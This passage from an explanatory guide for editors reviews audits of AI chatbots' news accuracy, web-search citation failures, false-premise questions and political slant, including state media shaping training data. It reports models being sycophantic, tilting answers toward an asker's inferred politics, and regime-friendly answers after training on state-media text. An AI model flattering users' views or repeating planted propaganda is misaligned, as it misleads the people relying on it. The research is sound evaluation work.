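In the EBU study, 271 journalists graded answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant produced it, so later developments couldn't count against an answer that was correct at the time. Project teams then checked that every significant issue had clear evidence and the right category. This check would have removed some false alarms but was less likely to catch errors the journalists had missed.

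The journalists worked for the broadcasters whose reporting the assistants were using, so they knew that reporting well but may also have been strict about how an assistant represented it. The EBU's account of its quality control gives no rate of agreement between graders, so it's hard to know how much the results depend on individual judgement. *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics* describes a design in which one group of experts wrote reference descriptions of each topic and a different group scored the chatbots.

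The EBU also didn't have journalists grade ordinary news articles by the same rules, so there is no error rate for human journalism to compare with the 45%. It acknowledges that all media organisations sometimes make the same types of errors, and some of the 45% may reflect standards that published journalism wouldn't always meet.

AI models graded the 12,542 responses that Forum AI calls "expert-judged". Experts wrote the standards and labelled examples, which Forum AI used to adjust the models' instructions. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue that this method combines experts' reasoning with the scale of automation. They support this with results on source quality and neutrality, but a different grader produced the factual error rates.

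Checking facts was the hardest task for the experts. Wilde and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for neutrality and 0.39 for factual claims. In one case, the experts could reasonably disagree about whether "most states" openly say that the UN Security Council has a legitimacy problem. Senior experts settled such disagreements to produce the final labels.

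The AI grader matched those labels only moderately well. Its F1 score, which falls when a grader misses false claims or flags true ones, was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.86 for neutrality. In its announcement, Forum AI cites 86% agreement with experts but doesn't mention the lower factual score. The factual grader also tended to reject claims that experts had accepted. After reviewing more than 200 such cases, Forum AI concluded that about 85% of all the grader's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible.

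Even a low rate of false alarms can inflate a per-answer error rate. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of true claims will flag at least one claim in about 16% of flawless answers that contain 17 claims each. The false-alarm rate for ChatGPT must have been below 1%, since the grader flagged only 0.85% of its claims in total. It could have been higher for models that make vaguer or more disputable claims.

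ChatGPT's lead may be overstated because the factual grader ran partly on GPT-5.5, the model that produced ChatGPT's answers. The grader could search the web, but a model may still miss its own mistakes if it misreads a source the same way twice. Having people or another company's model grade a sample of the answers would show whether this affected the scores.

### Which products, and when

The EBU collected its answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, when free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and free Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Forum AI tested versions available on 10 May 2026. It used the developers' programming interfaces, with web search available and reasoning effort set to high, so its results don't show what a reader would have got from a free app. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since.

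Access to sources can differ as well. Many of the EBU's broadcasters normally try to block AI assistants from their sites but lifted the blocks for the test. With the blocks in place, the assistants would have had less of the broadcasters' reporting to draw on.

The best evidence of change over time comes from the BBC, which took part in two rounds. The share of AI answers in its sample with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 (362 answers) to 37% in mid-2025 (237 answers). The 45% is not directly comparable with the earlier BBC figure because it includes other broadcasters and languages. If each answer were an independent draw, the 14-point fall would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so it is probably more than chance. Serious accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, with a margin of about 7 points, so that improvement could be chance.

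Other changes between the rounds complicate the comparison. The BBC switched from paid to free versions of three of the assistants, which may have hidden some improvement. It also had to choose the later questions further in advance, so they were less likely to concern fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants.

The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The research is slow to repeat because journalists could need several hours to check one answer. When the EBU called for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of news in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results.

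NewsGuard repeated its audit in January 2026, testing 11 chatbots on ten false claims. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28%, down from 35%. That drop is smaller than the change between June and July 2025, so it isn't good evidence of progress. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions in August 2026, but that test used different claims.

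### What the auditors have at stake

The EBU's members want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, with clearer attribution and prominent links. A measure that counts missing links as serious failures supports their case. NewsGuard sells reliability ratings and has launched a chatbot that uses them, with a promise that the ratings will keep Russian and Chinese disinformation out of the chatbot's answers. Poor results for rival chatbots help NewsGuard sell its own. Forum AI would gain business if developers accepted its argument that they can't credibly grade their own work.

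None of this makes the results false, and developers have at least as strong an interest in favourable figures. But it does show where to look for choices that raise the headline error rate, and readers can correct for those choices more easily when testers publish the details. The EBU's counts let readers separate accuracy problems from sourcing problems, and NewsGuard's refusal rates let them recalculate its comparison. Forum AI keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train for them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the grades. Anthropic responded to the results by asking to review the underlying data.

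### Comparing two audits

The headline error rates from the EBU's 2025 test of chatbots and Forum AI's 2026 test count different errors. The EBU's 20% includes only serious inaccuracies, while Forum AI's rate of about 30% also includes minor ones. Adding the minor inaccuracies that the EBU's journalists recorded raises its rate to about 48%, which suggests that chatbots became more accurate between the two tests, although the headline rates alone suggest the opposite.

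Neither conclusion is reliable, because the questions, products and graders also changed. To measure progress, an auditor would need to ask equally difficult questions and grade both sets of answers by the same rules. Without such a test, it is better to use each audit for the narrower question it can answer.

| Audit | Headline result | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, May–June 2025 | 45% of answers had a significant issue | How often did free assistants fall short of public broadcasters' standards on common news questions? |
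| BBC answers only, December 2024 to mid-2025 | Significant issues fell from 51% to 37% | Did answers improve by the BBC's standards? |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Chatbots repeated 35% of false claims | How often did chatbots repeat a known falsehood when a prompt raised it? |
| Forum AI, May 2026, elections | 90% of answers failed at least one test | How often did an election answer fall short on facts, neutrality or sources? |
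| Forum AI, May 2026, factual errors | 9% to 43% of answers, depending on the model | How often did an AI grader find at least one false claim in an answer? |

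## Checking answers built on web search

Chatbots can now search the web before they answer. In this step, called retrieval, the program fetches documents for the model to use. Retrieval supplies facts from after the training cut-off, and it gives the editor links to follow, which makes the answer easier to check than one produced without searching. But the answer also depends on which pages the search finds, and even a genuine, recent page can be about the wrong subject.

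### From question to citation

Suppose an editor asks a chatbot about last night's budget vote in Eastmere. The program writes one or more search queries, retrieves matching pages, ranks them, writes an answer from the highest-ranked ones and adds links. Each step can fail in its own way, as these invented examples show.

| Step | What can go wrong | What the editor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the query | The editor's question assumed that the budget passed, so the model searches for "Eastmere budget approved". | Every link shares the question's assumption. |
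| Retrieval | The local paper blocks the chatbot's crawler, and the council hasn't posted its minutes. | No link leads to a local or official source. |
| Ranking | A long article about last year's vote ranks above a short one about last night's. | The cited page has an old date. |
| Composition | The model reports the finance committee's vote as the full council's. | The figure is on the page but describes something else. |
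| Citation | The model attaches the link for the vote to a sentence about the deficit. | The page doesn't mention the deficit. |

Outsiders can rarely observe the first three steps, and repeating the search by hand may not reproduce them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) studied the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results, and found that 29.8% of the sites cited in those summaries did not appear on the first page of results for the same search.

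### How well chatbots answered same-day questions

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on news that the BBC had just published, over 14 days in February 2026. Each day the researchers collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash turned the articles into 25 questions per service a day, or 2,100 in total. Each question asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or a quotation, and offered five possible answers. The chatbots answered the same questions at about the same time, with their own web search switched on.

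| Chatbot | All six services | US and Canada (English) | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

Four of the six systems correctly answered more than 90% of questions about events that BBC journalists had typically reported within the previous day. Earlier systems scored between 60% and the low 80s on weekly news quizzes, though those questions were different.

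Editors don't usually give a chatbot five answers to choose from. On 6 April, Suzgun and colleagues asked chatbots one day's questions both with and without the options. Across 850 matched pairs, the chatbots got 86.9% right with the options and between 70% and 71% right without them, depending on which of three AI graders marked the answers. Lucky guesses explain only part of the difference, because a chatbot that knew 70.5% of the answers and picked at random for the rest would have scored about 76%. The options probably also helped chatbots choose the answer closest to what their search had found.

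The 70% figure is the better guide to newsroom use. The other 30% includes replies such as "I could not find" as well as false statements, because the graders counted both as wrong.

Without web search, the models' accuracy on the US and Canada questions fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day, out of 25 questions. Blind guessing would have scored 20%, so the models still did fairly well on events they had no information about. Many questions were about new developments in familiar stories, where a model can often guess what is likely. An answer about last night's news that has no link may be such a guess, and Gemini 3 Pro gave no link in about 15% of its answers.

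The test conditions were favourable because the BBC is prominent on the web and the questions were precisely worded and stated the date. A reporter asking loosely about a small local paper's story would probably get worse results. The researchers didn't have human readers answer the same questions for comparison. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have since replaced the models tested, so the scores describe early 2026. The kinds of failure are likely to last longer, because even a better model can't read a page that its search doesn't find.

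### Why the answers were wrong

Suzgun and colleagues had three AI models sort all 1,497 errors by cause. The last column below shows each group as a share of the 12,600 answers in the test.

| Cause | Share of errors | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% | 4.6% |
| The search found a related source with different details | 32.7% | 3.9% |
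| The reply was malformed, although the model had found the right information | 9.2% | 1.1% |
| The model overrode the sources with its own reasoning or prior beliefs | 8.2% | 1.0% |
| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| The model misread the right source | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| The model confused dates or used outdated information | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| The model dropped or misapplied a qualifier such as "proposed" | 1.5% | 0.2% |

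The first two causes account for 71.5% of the errors, while misreading the right source affected only about one answer in 250. An editor will therefore usually learn more by checking whether the chatbot found the right page than whether it understood the page. The percentages are approximate, because all three AI models agreed on the cause of only 54.5% of the errors, and each chose a different cause for 141 of them. The categories also don't separate the search engine's errors from the model's, because the model writes the queries and helps choose the sources.

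A source can be related to a question and still mislead. The BBC had reported that American tariff revenue reached $240 billion in the previous year. When asked about the tariffs, Gemini 3 Pro found figures of $240 billion, $264 billion, $287 billion and $320 billion, and answered $320 billion. Some of the figures were annual rates, others were totals, and one covered the year only up to November. A reader who followed the links would have found $320 billion there, so it is more useful to check whether a number covers the right period and measures the right thing.

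When a search misses a detail, a model may infer it from other information. After a school shooting in British Columbia, the BBC reported that a town councillor had waited until after 17:00 to learn that his wife was safe. Gemini 3 Pro did not find that report. It found that the lockdown began at about 13:20 and lasted "more than two hours", and answered 15:30, inferring one man's experience from a general account of the day. An editor would need to cut that time even if it had turned out to be right.

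Some of the "errors" are arguably not errors. The BBC reported that the television series *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers. Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from figures for each season, answered five million and was marked wrong. The test measured agreement with a BBC article, so some of the 32.7% are disagreements between sources, and the BBC's figure may not have been the better one. Malformed replies also result partly from the test. GPT-5 once explained correctly that India's foreign intelligence agency belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, but gave the letter for a different ministry.

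### The gap in Hindi

The chatbots averaged 79.3% accuracy in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five services. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish all came within 2.4 points of English, so asking in a language other than English doesn't by itself explain the low Hindi score.

Most of the gap between Hindi and English appears when the chatbot searches for sources, so poor understanding of Hindi doesn't seem to be the cause either. With search switched off, accuracy in Hindi was near 60%, about the same as in English. Searching added only 15 points for GPT-5 in Hindi, compared with 31 in English.

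The citations suggest that the chatbots go wrong by relying on English-language sources. For questions in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, GPT-5 answered 10%, which matches the 10–12% given by English-language maritime sources instead of the 7% reported by BBC Hindi. Suzgun and colleagues found similar substitutions in models from all four companies.

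The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. English Wikipedia made up only 3.1% of the citations for Hindi questions. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a user in India would get. BBC Hindi also publishes more local, transport and education stories, which were harder for chatbots in every language. Comparing stories on the same topic narrowed the gap but did not close it.

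An editor checking a foreign story can check which languages the linked sources are in. If the story is about a village council's decision in Uttar Pradesh and every link is in English, the chatbot may have missed reports by journalists who were there. The editor can then ask again in Hindi and request Hindi sources by name, which may turn up those reports.

### False premises

A false premise is a factual error built into a question. Users introduce one when they misremember a name or mix up two stories. Suzgun and colleagues tested how chatbots handle false premises by changing one detail in each of 100 English questions and adding a sixth option, such as "Insufficient information to answer".

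One altered question was about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe in California. After a statement that all nine missing people had been found dead, the question was how Sheriff Shannan Moon had described "the group of six survivors". A search would find the sheriff's description of a group of six friends, including a pair of sisters, and three mountain guides. One option repeats that description almost word for word, so a model that matches the question to the article will choose it.

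But the sheriff was describing the dead. A reader can catch the mistake by adding, because six friends and three guides make nine people and the question asks about six. The other four descriptions also add up to nine, so they can't be right either. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information.

The four chatbots in this test had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same service, but scored only 19% to 70% on the altered questions.

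| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Grok 4 often reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake in the question, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet often mentioned it and still chose a wrong answer. An editor may find the warning more useful than the answer, since it shows that the question needs checking. But the researchers looked for these warnings in the models' reasoning, so someone who read only the final line could miss them.

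A model can also repeat a serious falsehood while getting a minor detail nearly right. After the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson died in February 2026, GPT-5 received an altered question about the birth name of his son, Jesse Jackson Jr., which falsely described the son as having died at 84. GPT-5 gave the son's name and cited two pages that supported it, but did not mention that he was alive. A reporter who checked only the birth name would have missed the false claim about his death.

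These results come from four days of English questions that the researchers designed to mislead, so they don't show how often chatbots get ordinary questions wrong. Chatbots may also do better with well-known falsehoods. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a question asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled. Every chatbot in that August 2026 test caught the error. News organisations had reason to rebut that claim publicly, but nobody publishes a rebuttal when a reporter privately confuses victims with survivors.

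The best protection is to remove the assumption from the question. An editor can ask what the Eastmere council decided about its budget, rather than why it approved the budget, and ask for the reasons once a source has confirmed the decision.

### Three checks on a citation

Links don't show that an answer is right. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 97.8% of its answers but came fifth of six in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links least often and came third. A citation is evidence only if the page exists, contains or leads to original reporting, and supports the sentence beside it. Many answers don't meet these conditions; the EBU found significant sourcing problems in 31% of those it checked.

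**Does the page exist?** The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran the early baseline test, published in March 2025 as Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked eight AI search tools to name each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools still gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited addresses that led to error pages.

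Few people use a chatbot to identify a passage, and the researchers ran each query only once. Invented web addresses also seem to have become less of a problem, at least in Google's summaries. In spring 2026, Xu and colleagues collected the pages that AI Overviews cited, leaving out social media, and were able to get text from more than 99% of them. Checking that a link works is still worthwhile because it takes only a click.

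**Is the cited page the original?** In the Tow Center's test, DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of 200 excerpts. Other tools named the right article but linked to a copy on a site such as Yahoo News. Even an exact copy may lack a later correction, and five copies of one report still count as one source. An editor can also use the original to find out who the reporter spoke to.

Chatbots often don't name the outlet whose reporting they used. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked four models about 140 Canadian news articles with search switched on. When the questions were general, between 1% and 16% of answers named the outlet behind the story, depending on the model. When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, between 74% and 97% did. Some of that increase is trivial, since the model could repeat the name from the question, but asking for the outlet and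 the link takes an editor almost no effort.

Xu and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis, carried out the largest test of whether the pages an AI summary cites support its claims. Over 40 days they ran 55,393 popular searches and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. The feature reaches 2.5 billion people a month, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). They used an AI model to divide the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the full text of the pages its summary cited.

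| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. |
| Support in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. The pages gave only the previous year's end time and the usual length. |
| No mention of the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS. The pages named other sellers. |
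| A contradiction | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. The source described a loop around it, without entering orbit. |
| Conflicting accounts | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024. One page gave 2023. |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. Two people checked 100 of the AI model's verdicts and agreed with 98, so the comparison seems sound. A bigger limitation is that the researchers did not collect pages from social media or video sites, which may have supported some of the claims. If every unsupported claim in a summary that cited such a page was supported by it, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some accurate claims also looked wrong because weather figures changed after Google wrote the summary and before the researchers saved the page.

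A claim passed if any page cited in the summary supported it, and the typical summary cited eight, so the link beside a particular sentence could still have led to the wrong page. Whole summaries did much worse than single claims, with only 41.9% having every claim supported. Political summaries did better than average, with support for about 94% of their claims.

The 11% measures faithfulness to the cited pages, not factual accuracy, so an editor can use it to estimate how often opening the link will not be enough to check the answer.

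An answer can also be wrong when its number appears on the cited page. The BBC reported that the Canadian series *Heated Rivalry* cost less than C$5 million an episode, which it converted to US$3.6 million. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found an article giving "about $3.6 million" and answered C$3.6 million. An editor who checked only that "3.6" was on the cited page would have published the wrong currency.

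### Which journalism a chatbot can read

The best report on a story may be missing from an answer because the chatbot's developer had no permission to use it. A publisher can list the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) it wants to keep out in a file called robots.txt on its website. The file isn't legally binding, and developers differ in how closely they follow it. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that about 75% of the publishers it sampled had blocked a crawler connected with OpenAI at some point.

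Other publishers sell licences, which can give an AI company a direct feed of articles so that it no longer needs to crawl the site. *Revealed* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, shows how these blocks and deals affect answers. IPPR put 100 news queries to four AI tools. ChatGPT cited the *Guardian*, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers. It never cited the BBC, Britain's most widely used news source, which has tried to keep AI companies out. OpenAI told City AM, in *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, that it respects the choice of publishers such as BBC News that don't allow ChatGPT to use their work.

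Two products from one company can differ just as much. Google's Gemini never cited the BBC either, but Google's AI Overviews cited it for 52.5% of the queries that produced a summary. The difference is probably due to the controls Google gives publishers. They can block Gemini without affecting their place in Google's search results. But to keep their pages out of AI Overviews in spring 2026, they had to use settings that also affected ordinary search, as Xu and colleagues point out. Few news sites can do without traffic from Google.

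*AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in IPPR's experiment, an average of 34% of each tool's citations to journalism went to a single outlet. This is a reason not to treat a chatbot's most frequent source as the best one, although the experiment was small and only 61 queries produced an AI Overview.

Blocking a crawler doesn't keep a publisher's facts out of an answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC in the February test, yet it answered 90.4% of the questions about BBC stories correctly by using other sources. Paywalls have a similarly limited effect. Bridgman and Owen found that models reproduced some of an article's distinctive reporting in 64% of answers about paywalled stories and 70% of answers about free ones. The models could usually find a free version elsewhere, and some also cited paywalled pages directly.

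When a news outlet blocks a chatbot, the chatbot's answers are further removed from the original reporting. If the only outlet with a reporter in the Eastmere council chamber blocks the chatbot, the answer will come from someone's summary of that outlet's story, and "the clerk believes" may have become a statement of fact in that summary. An exclusive with no free version may not appear at all.

A licence doesn't guarantee accurate citation either. In the Tow Center's test, ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, although the paper's owner, Hearst, had a partnership with OpenAI. *Time*, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers the tools identified most accurately. Those results date from February 2025, so an editor who wants to know how accurately a chatbot cites a particular outlet today can test it on ten of that outlet's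 recent stories.

### Checking one answer

Suppose a chatbot gives this answer, with two links: "The Eastmere council rejected the budget on Tuesday by seven votes to five, after the mayor warned of a $40 million deficit." An editor can check it as follows.

1. **List the claims.** The answer contains five: the council rejected the budget, it did so on Tuesday, the vote was seven to five, the mayor gave a warning beforehand, and the deficit was $40 million. If the editor had asked why the council rejected the budget, the rejection came from the question and needs a source as much as the rest.
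2. **Open both links.** The editor checks that each page loads, when it appeared and who wrote it. One is the local paper's report. The other is a news portal's copy of the same report, so the answer has one source.
3. **Find the passage behind each claim.** The person, event, date and unit all have to match. The report confirms the rejection, the day and the mayor's warning. It also contains the words "seven to five", but they describe the finance committee's vote a week earlier. The $40 million is there as well.
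4. **Search for disagreement.** The editor uses neutral words, such as "Eastmere budget vote result", in an ordinary search engine and in the language of the place. If reports differ, the editor compares what each one measured and when. This search finds only more copies of the same report.
5. **Go to the source closest to the event.** The clerk gives the council's vote as eight to four. The budget papers put the deficit at $4 million, so the local paper had misprinted it.

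Both wrong figures were on the cited page, so when a figure could damage someone or change the story, the editor should do more than check that it appears there. If no one has time to confirm a minor detail, it is quicker to leave it out.

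## Checking for slant in wording and selection

An editor who has corrected the vote and the deficit in the Eastmere report can still publish a slanted story. "The council rejected the budget despite a $4 million deficit" makes the councillors sound reckless, while "The council rejected the budget and its 3% tax rise" makes them sound protective of residents. Both sentences are accurate and would pass a check against the budget papers.

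### How accurate text can lean

Slant is easiest to notice in word choice, as when a report calls a tax rise a "raid". Slant in the order of facts is harder to spot. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that a speech sounds worse if a sentence mentions its good reception first and its controversial claims last than the other way round.

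Omissions can be even harder to spot, because the reader has to know what is missing. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes an answer about the death penalty from one of Alibaba's models. The answer gave fairness and the value of life as reasons for abolition, but did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime.

A report can also be slanted if it quotes one side more than the other or drops the attribution from a quotation. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found that models turned concerns quoted in news articles into their own assertions. For example, "The mayor fears the deficit will double" becomes "the deficit will double", and the reader no longer knows that the prediction came from a politician with a budget to pass.

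Finally, a report can treat one view as the default. Its writer might ask opponents of the tax rise how they would pay for the library, but never ask supporters how households would pay the tax.

Some slant is visible only when two answers are compared. Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and, separately, Islam. It criticised Christianity at length but declined to make "a blanket attack" on Islam, and its examples blamed extremist movements and patriarchal interpretations rather than the religion. Either answer might seem reasonable alone, but the model applied different standards to the two religions.

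### The political mix of the training text

One cause of slant is the text that models learn from. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled English documents from the collections used to train three open models, and used language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned either way, but among those there were 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

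The researchers also compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' answers to statements from European voting guides. The average correlation was 0.88. This doesn't prove that the documents caused the answers, because the positions in the different pretraining collections were also very similar (their average correlation was 0.96). A model's answers might therefore match a collection it wasn't trained on almost as well.

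*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's region affects the developer's choice of training data, supported languages and moderation rules. YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English, so Russian texts may influence it more than they would a model trained on many languages.

### How state media reaches the models

The best evidence that training text causes slant comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026 by Waight, Yang and colleagues at the University of Oregon, Purdue and three other American universities. The paper combined six studies to follow Chinese state media from the web into training data and then into chatbots' answers.

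Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* describes a search for Chinese state media text in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. The researchers looked for five-word sequences from 530,694 newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection. That was about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

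UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* reports that only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other pages, so a developer that excluded the known sites would still collect most of the material. The matching was imperfect, though, and some pages may have quoted state media to criticise it.

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for signs that those developers' models had been trained on the same state-media text. They gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of distinctive phrases from that text. The models completed 3–10% of them correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text.

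The researchers then continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 13B on state-coordinated articles. After only 6,400 articles, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Other Chinese media and general Chinese web text had less effect. The model originally answered that China was an autocratic country, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democratic one. The researchers caution in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added documents tend to influence a model more, so the same articles mixed into a full training run might have a smaller effect.

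If commercial models had learned from this material, their answers in Chinese should be more favourable to China than their answers in English. Nine people compared pairs of answers without knowing which language each was originally in, and judged the Chinese one more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the result was no different from chance, so the models weren't just more positive about everything in Chinese. Answers to real users' questions showed the same pattern.

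The last study, described on the project web page *Cross-National Audit*, extended the comparison to 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. For each country, the researchers asked roughly 135 politically sensitive questions in English and in the national language, then used a model to judge which answer in each pair reflected better on the government, leader or institution. The less free a country's press, the more often the national-language answer was the more favourable one. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little, and the national-language one was sometimes slightly less favourable. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom may differ in other ways, such as how much independent writing in their language is online.

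The published figures cover models that have since been retired, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the findings held. The repeat excluded any question that a model refused in either language. This has little effect on the results for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the cross-national questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so its results leave out many of the questions most sensitive for that model.

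Waight and colleagues do not claim that governments set out to influence chatbots or that AI companies meant to please those governments. Their comparison doesn't show which answer is fairer, because English-language text has its own slants.

Other languages and subjects show similar differences. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the balance of three models' answers about the war in Ukraine changed with the language of the question, in a pattern resembling public opinion and votes at the United Nations. Smaller languages may be especially exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collected 118 million state-media articles, reports that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

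Where the government controls the press, a chatbot asked a question in the local language may repeat the government's version of events along with the local reporting. An editor working on a story about such a country should ask in both that language and their own, and look into any point on which the answers differ.

### Raters, developers and the person asking

Post-training can add to the slant. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that reward models, which score answers at this stage, leaned left when trained on people's preferences, and that larger ones leaned further left.

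Ceron and colleagues found an even greater imbalance in the examples used to teach one open model, OLMo 3, to follow instructions, where left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to one. But the correlation between the model's positions and its training text was already 0.91 before this stage and rose only to 0.96 after it.

Developers also try to reduce slant. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes rewarding Claude for answers that don't identify it as conservative or liberal. Anthropic also gives Claude instructions about political balance in the system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation begins.

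A model may also slant its answer towards the apparent opinions of the person asking, which is known as sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. They changed only the description of the person asking.

| Who was asking | Share of answers closer to Democrats' than Republicans' |
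|---|---|
| Nobody specified | 70–77% |
| "A conservative Republican" | 14–43% |
| "A progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |

The ranges cover the six models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Republican label had a much larger effect, partly because answers that already lean left have little room to move further left. The models may also have partly treated the label as an instruction to write like a Republican. They seemed to treat their audience as left-leaning by default. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked which answer an unspecified person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, though such self-reports are weak evidence.

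Emotional wording in a prompt can affect a model differently from a stated identity. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that strongly charged liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones did. A reporter who begins a prompt with "our readers are fed up with tax rises" may get a different story from one who only supplies the facts.

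### What summaries soften

Summarising an article means choosing what to leave out, which could make it more or less slanted. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets and had the AI tools in Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser summarise each one. A language model labelled the political slant of the articles and summaries.

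About 95% of ideologically neutral articles got neutral summaries, while 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones got summaries that were less slanted than the originals. The tools also toned down anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it. That may make a summary fairer, but it could mislead readers if the anger was the news, as when residents shout down the mayor at a public meeting.

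The summaries softened articles about Republicans unevenly, neutralising 41.2% of the 835 favourable ones but only 22.6% of the 4,203 hostile ones. For Democrats, the figures were nearly equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. Hostile articles about Republicans outnumbered favourable ones by about five to one, and among the summaries that kept the original stance, the ratio rose to about 6.6 to one. A digest of many summaries can therefore be more lopsided than the original coverage, even when each summary is milder than its article. Xia and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how the articles expressed praise and criticism, rather than from a preference in the tools.

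An ordinary accuracy check won't catch slant in wording and selection. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), which tested summaries written by 27 models, notes that standard measures of summary quality largely miss changes in perspective.

### Measuring slant in current models

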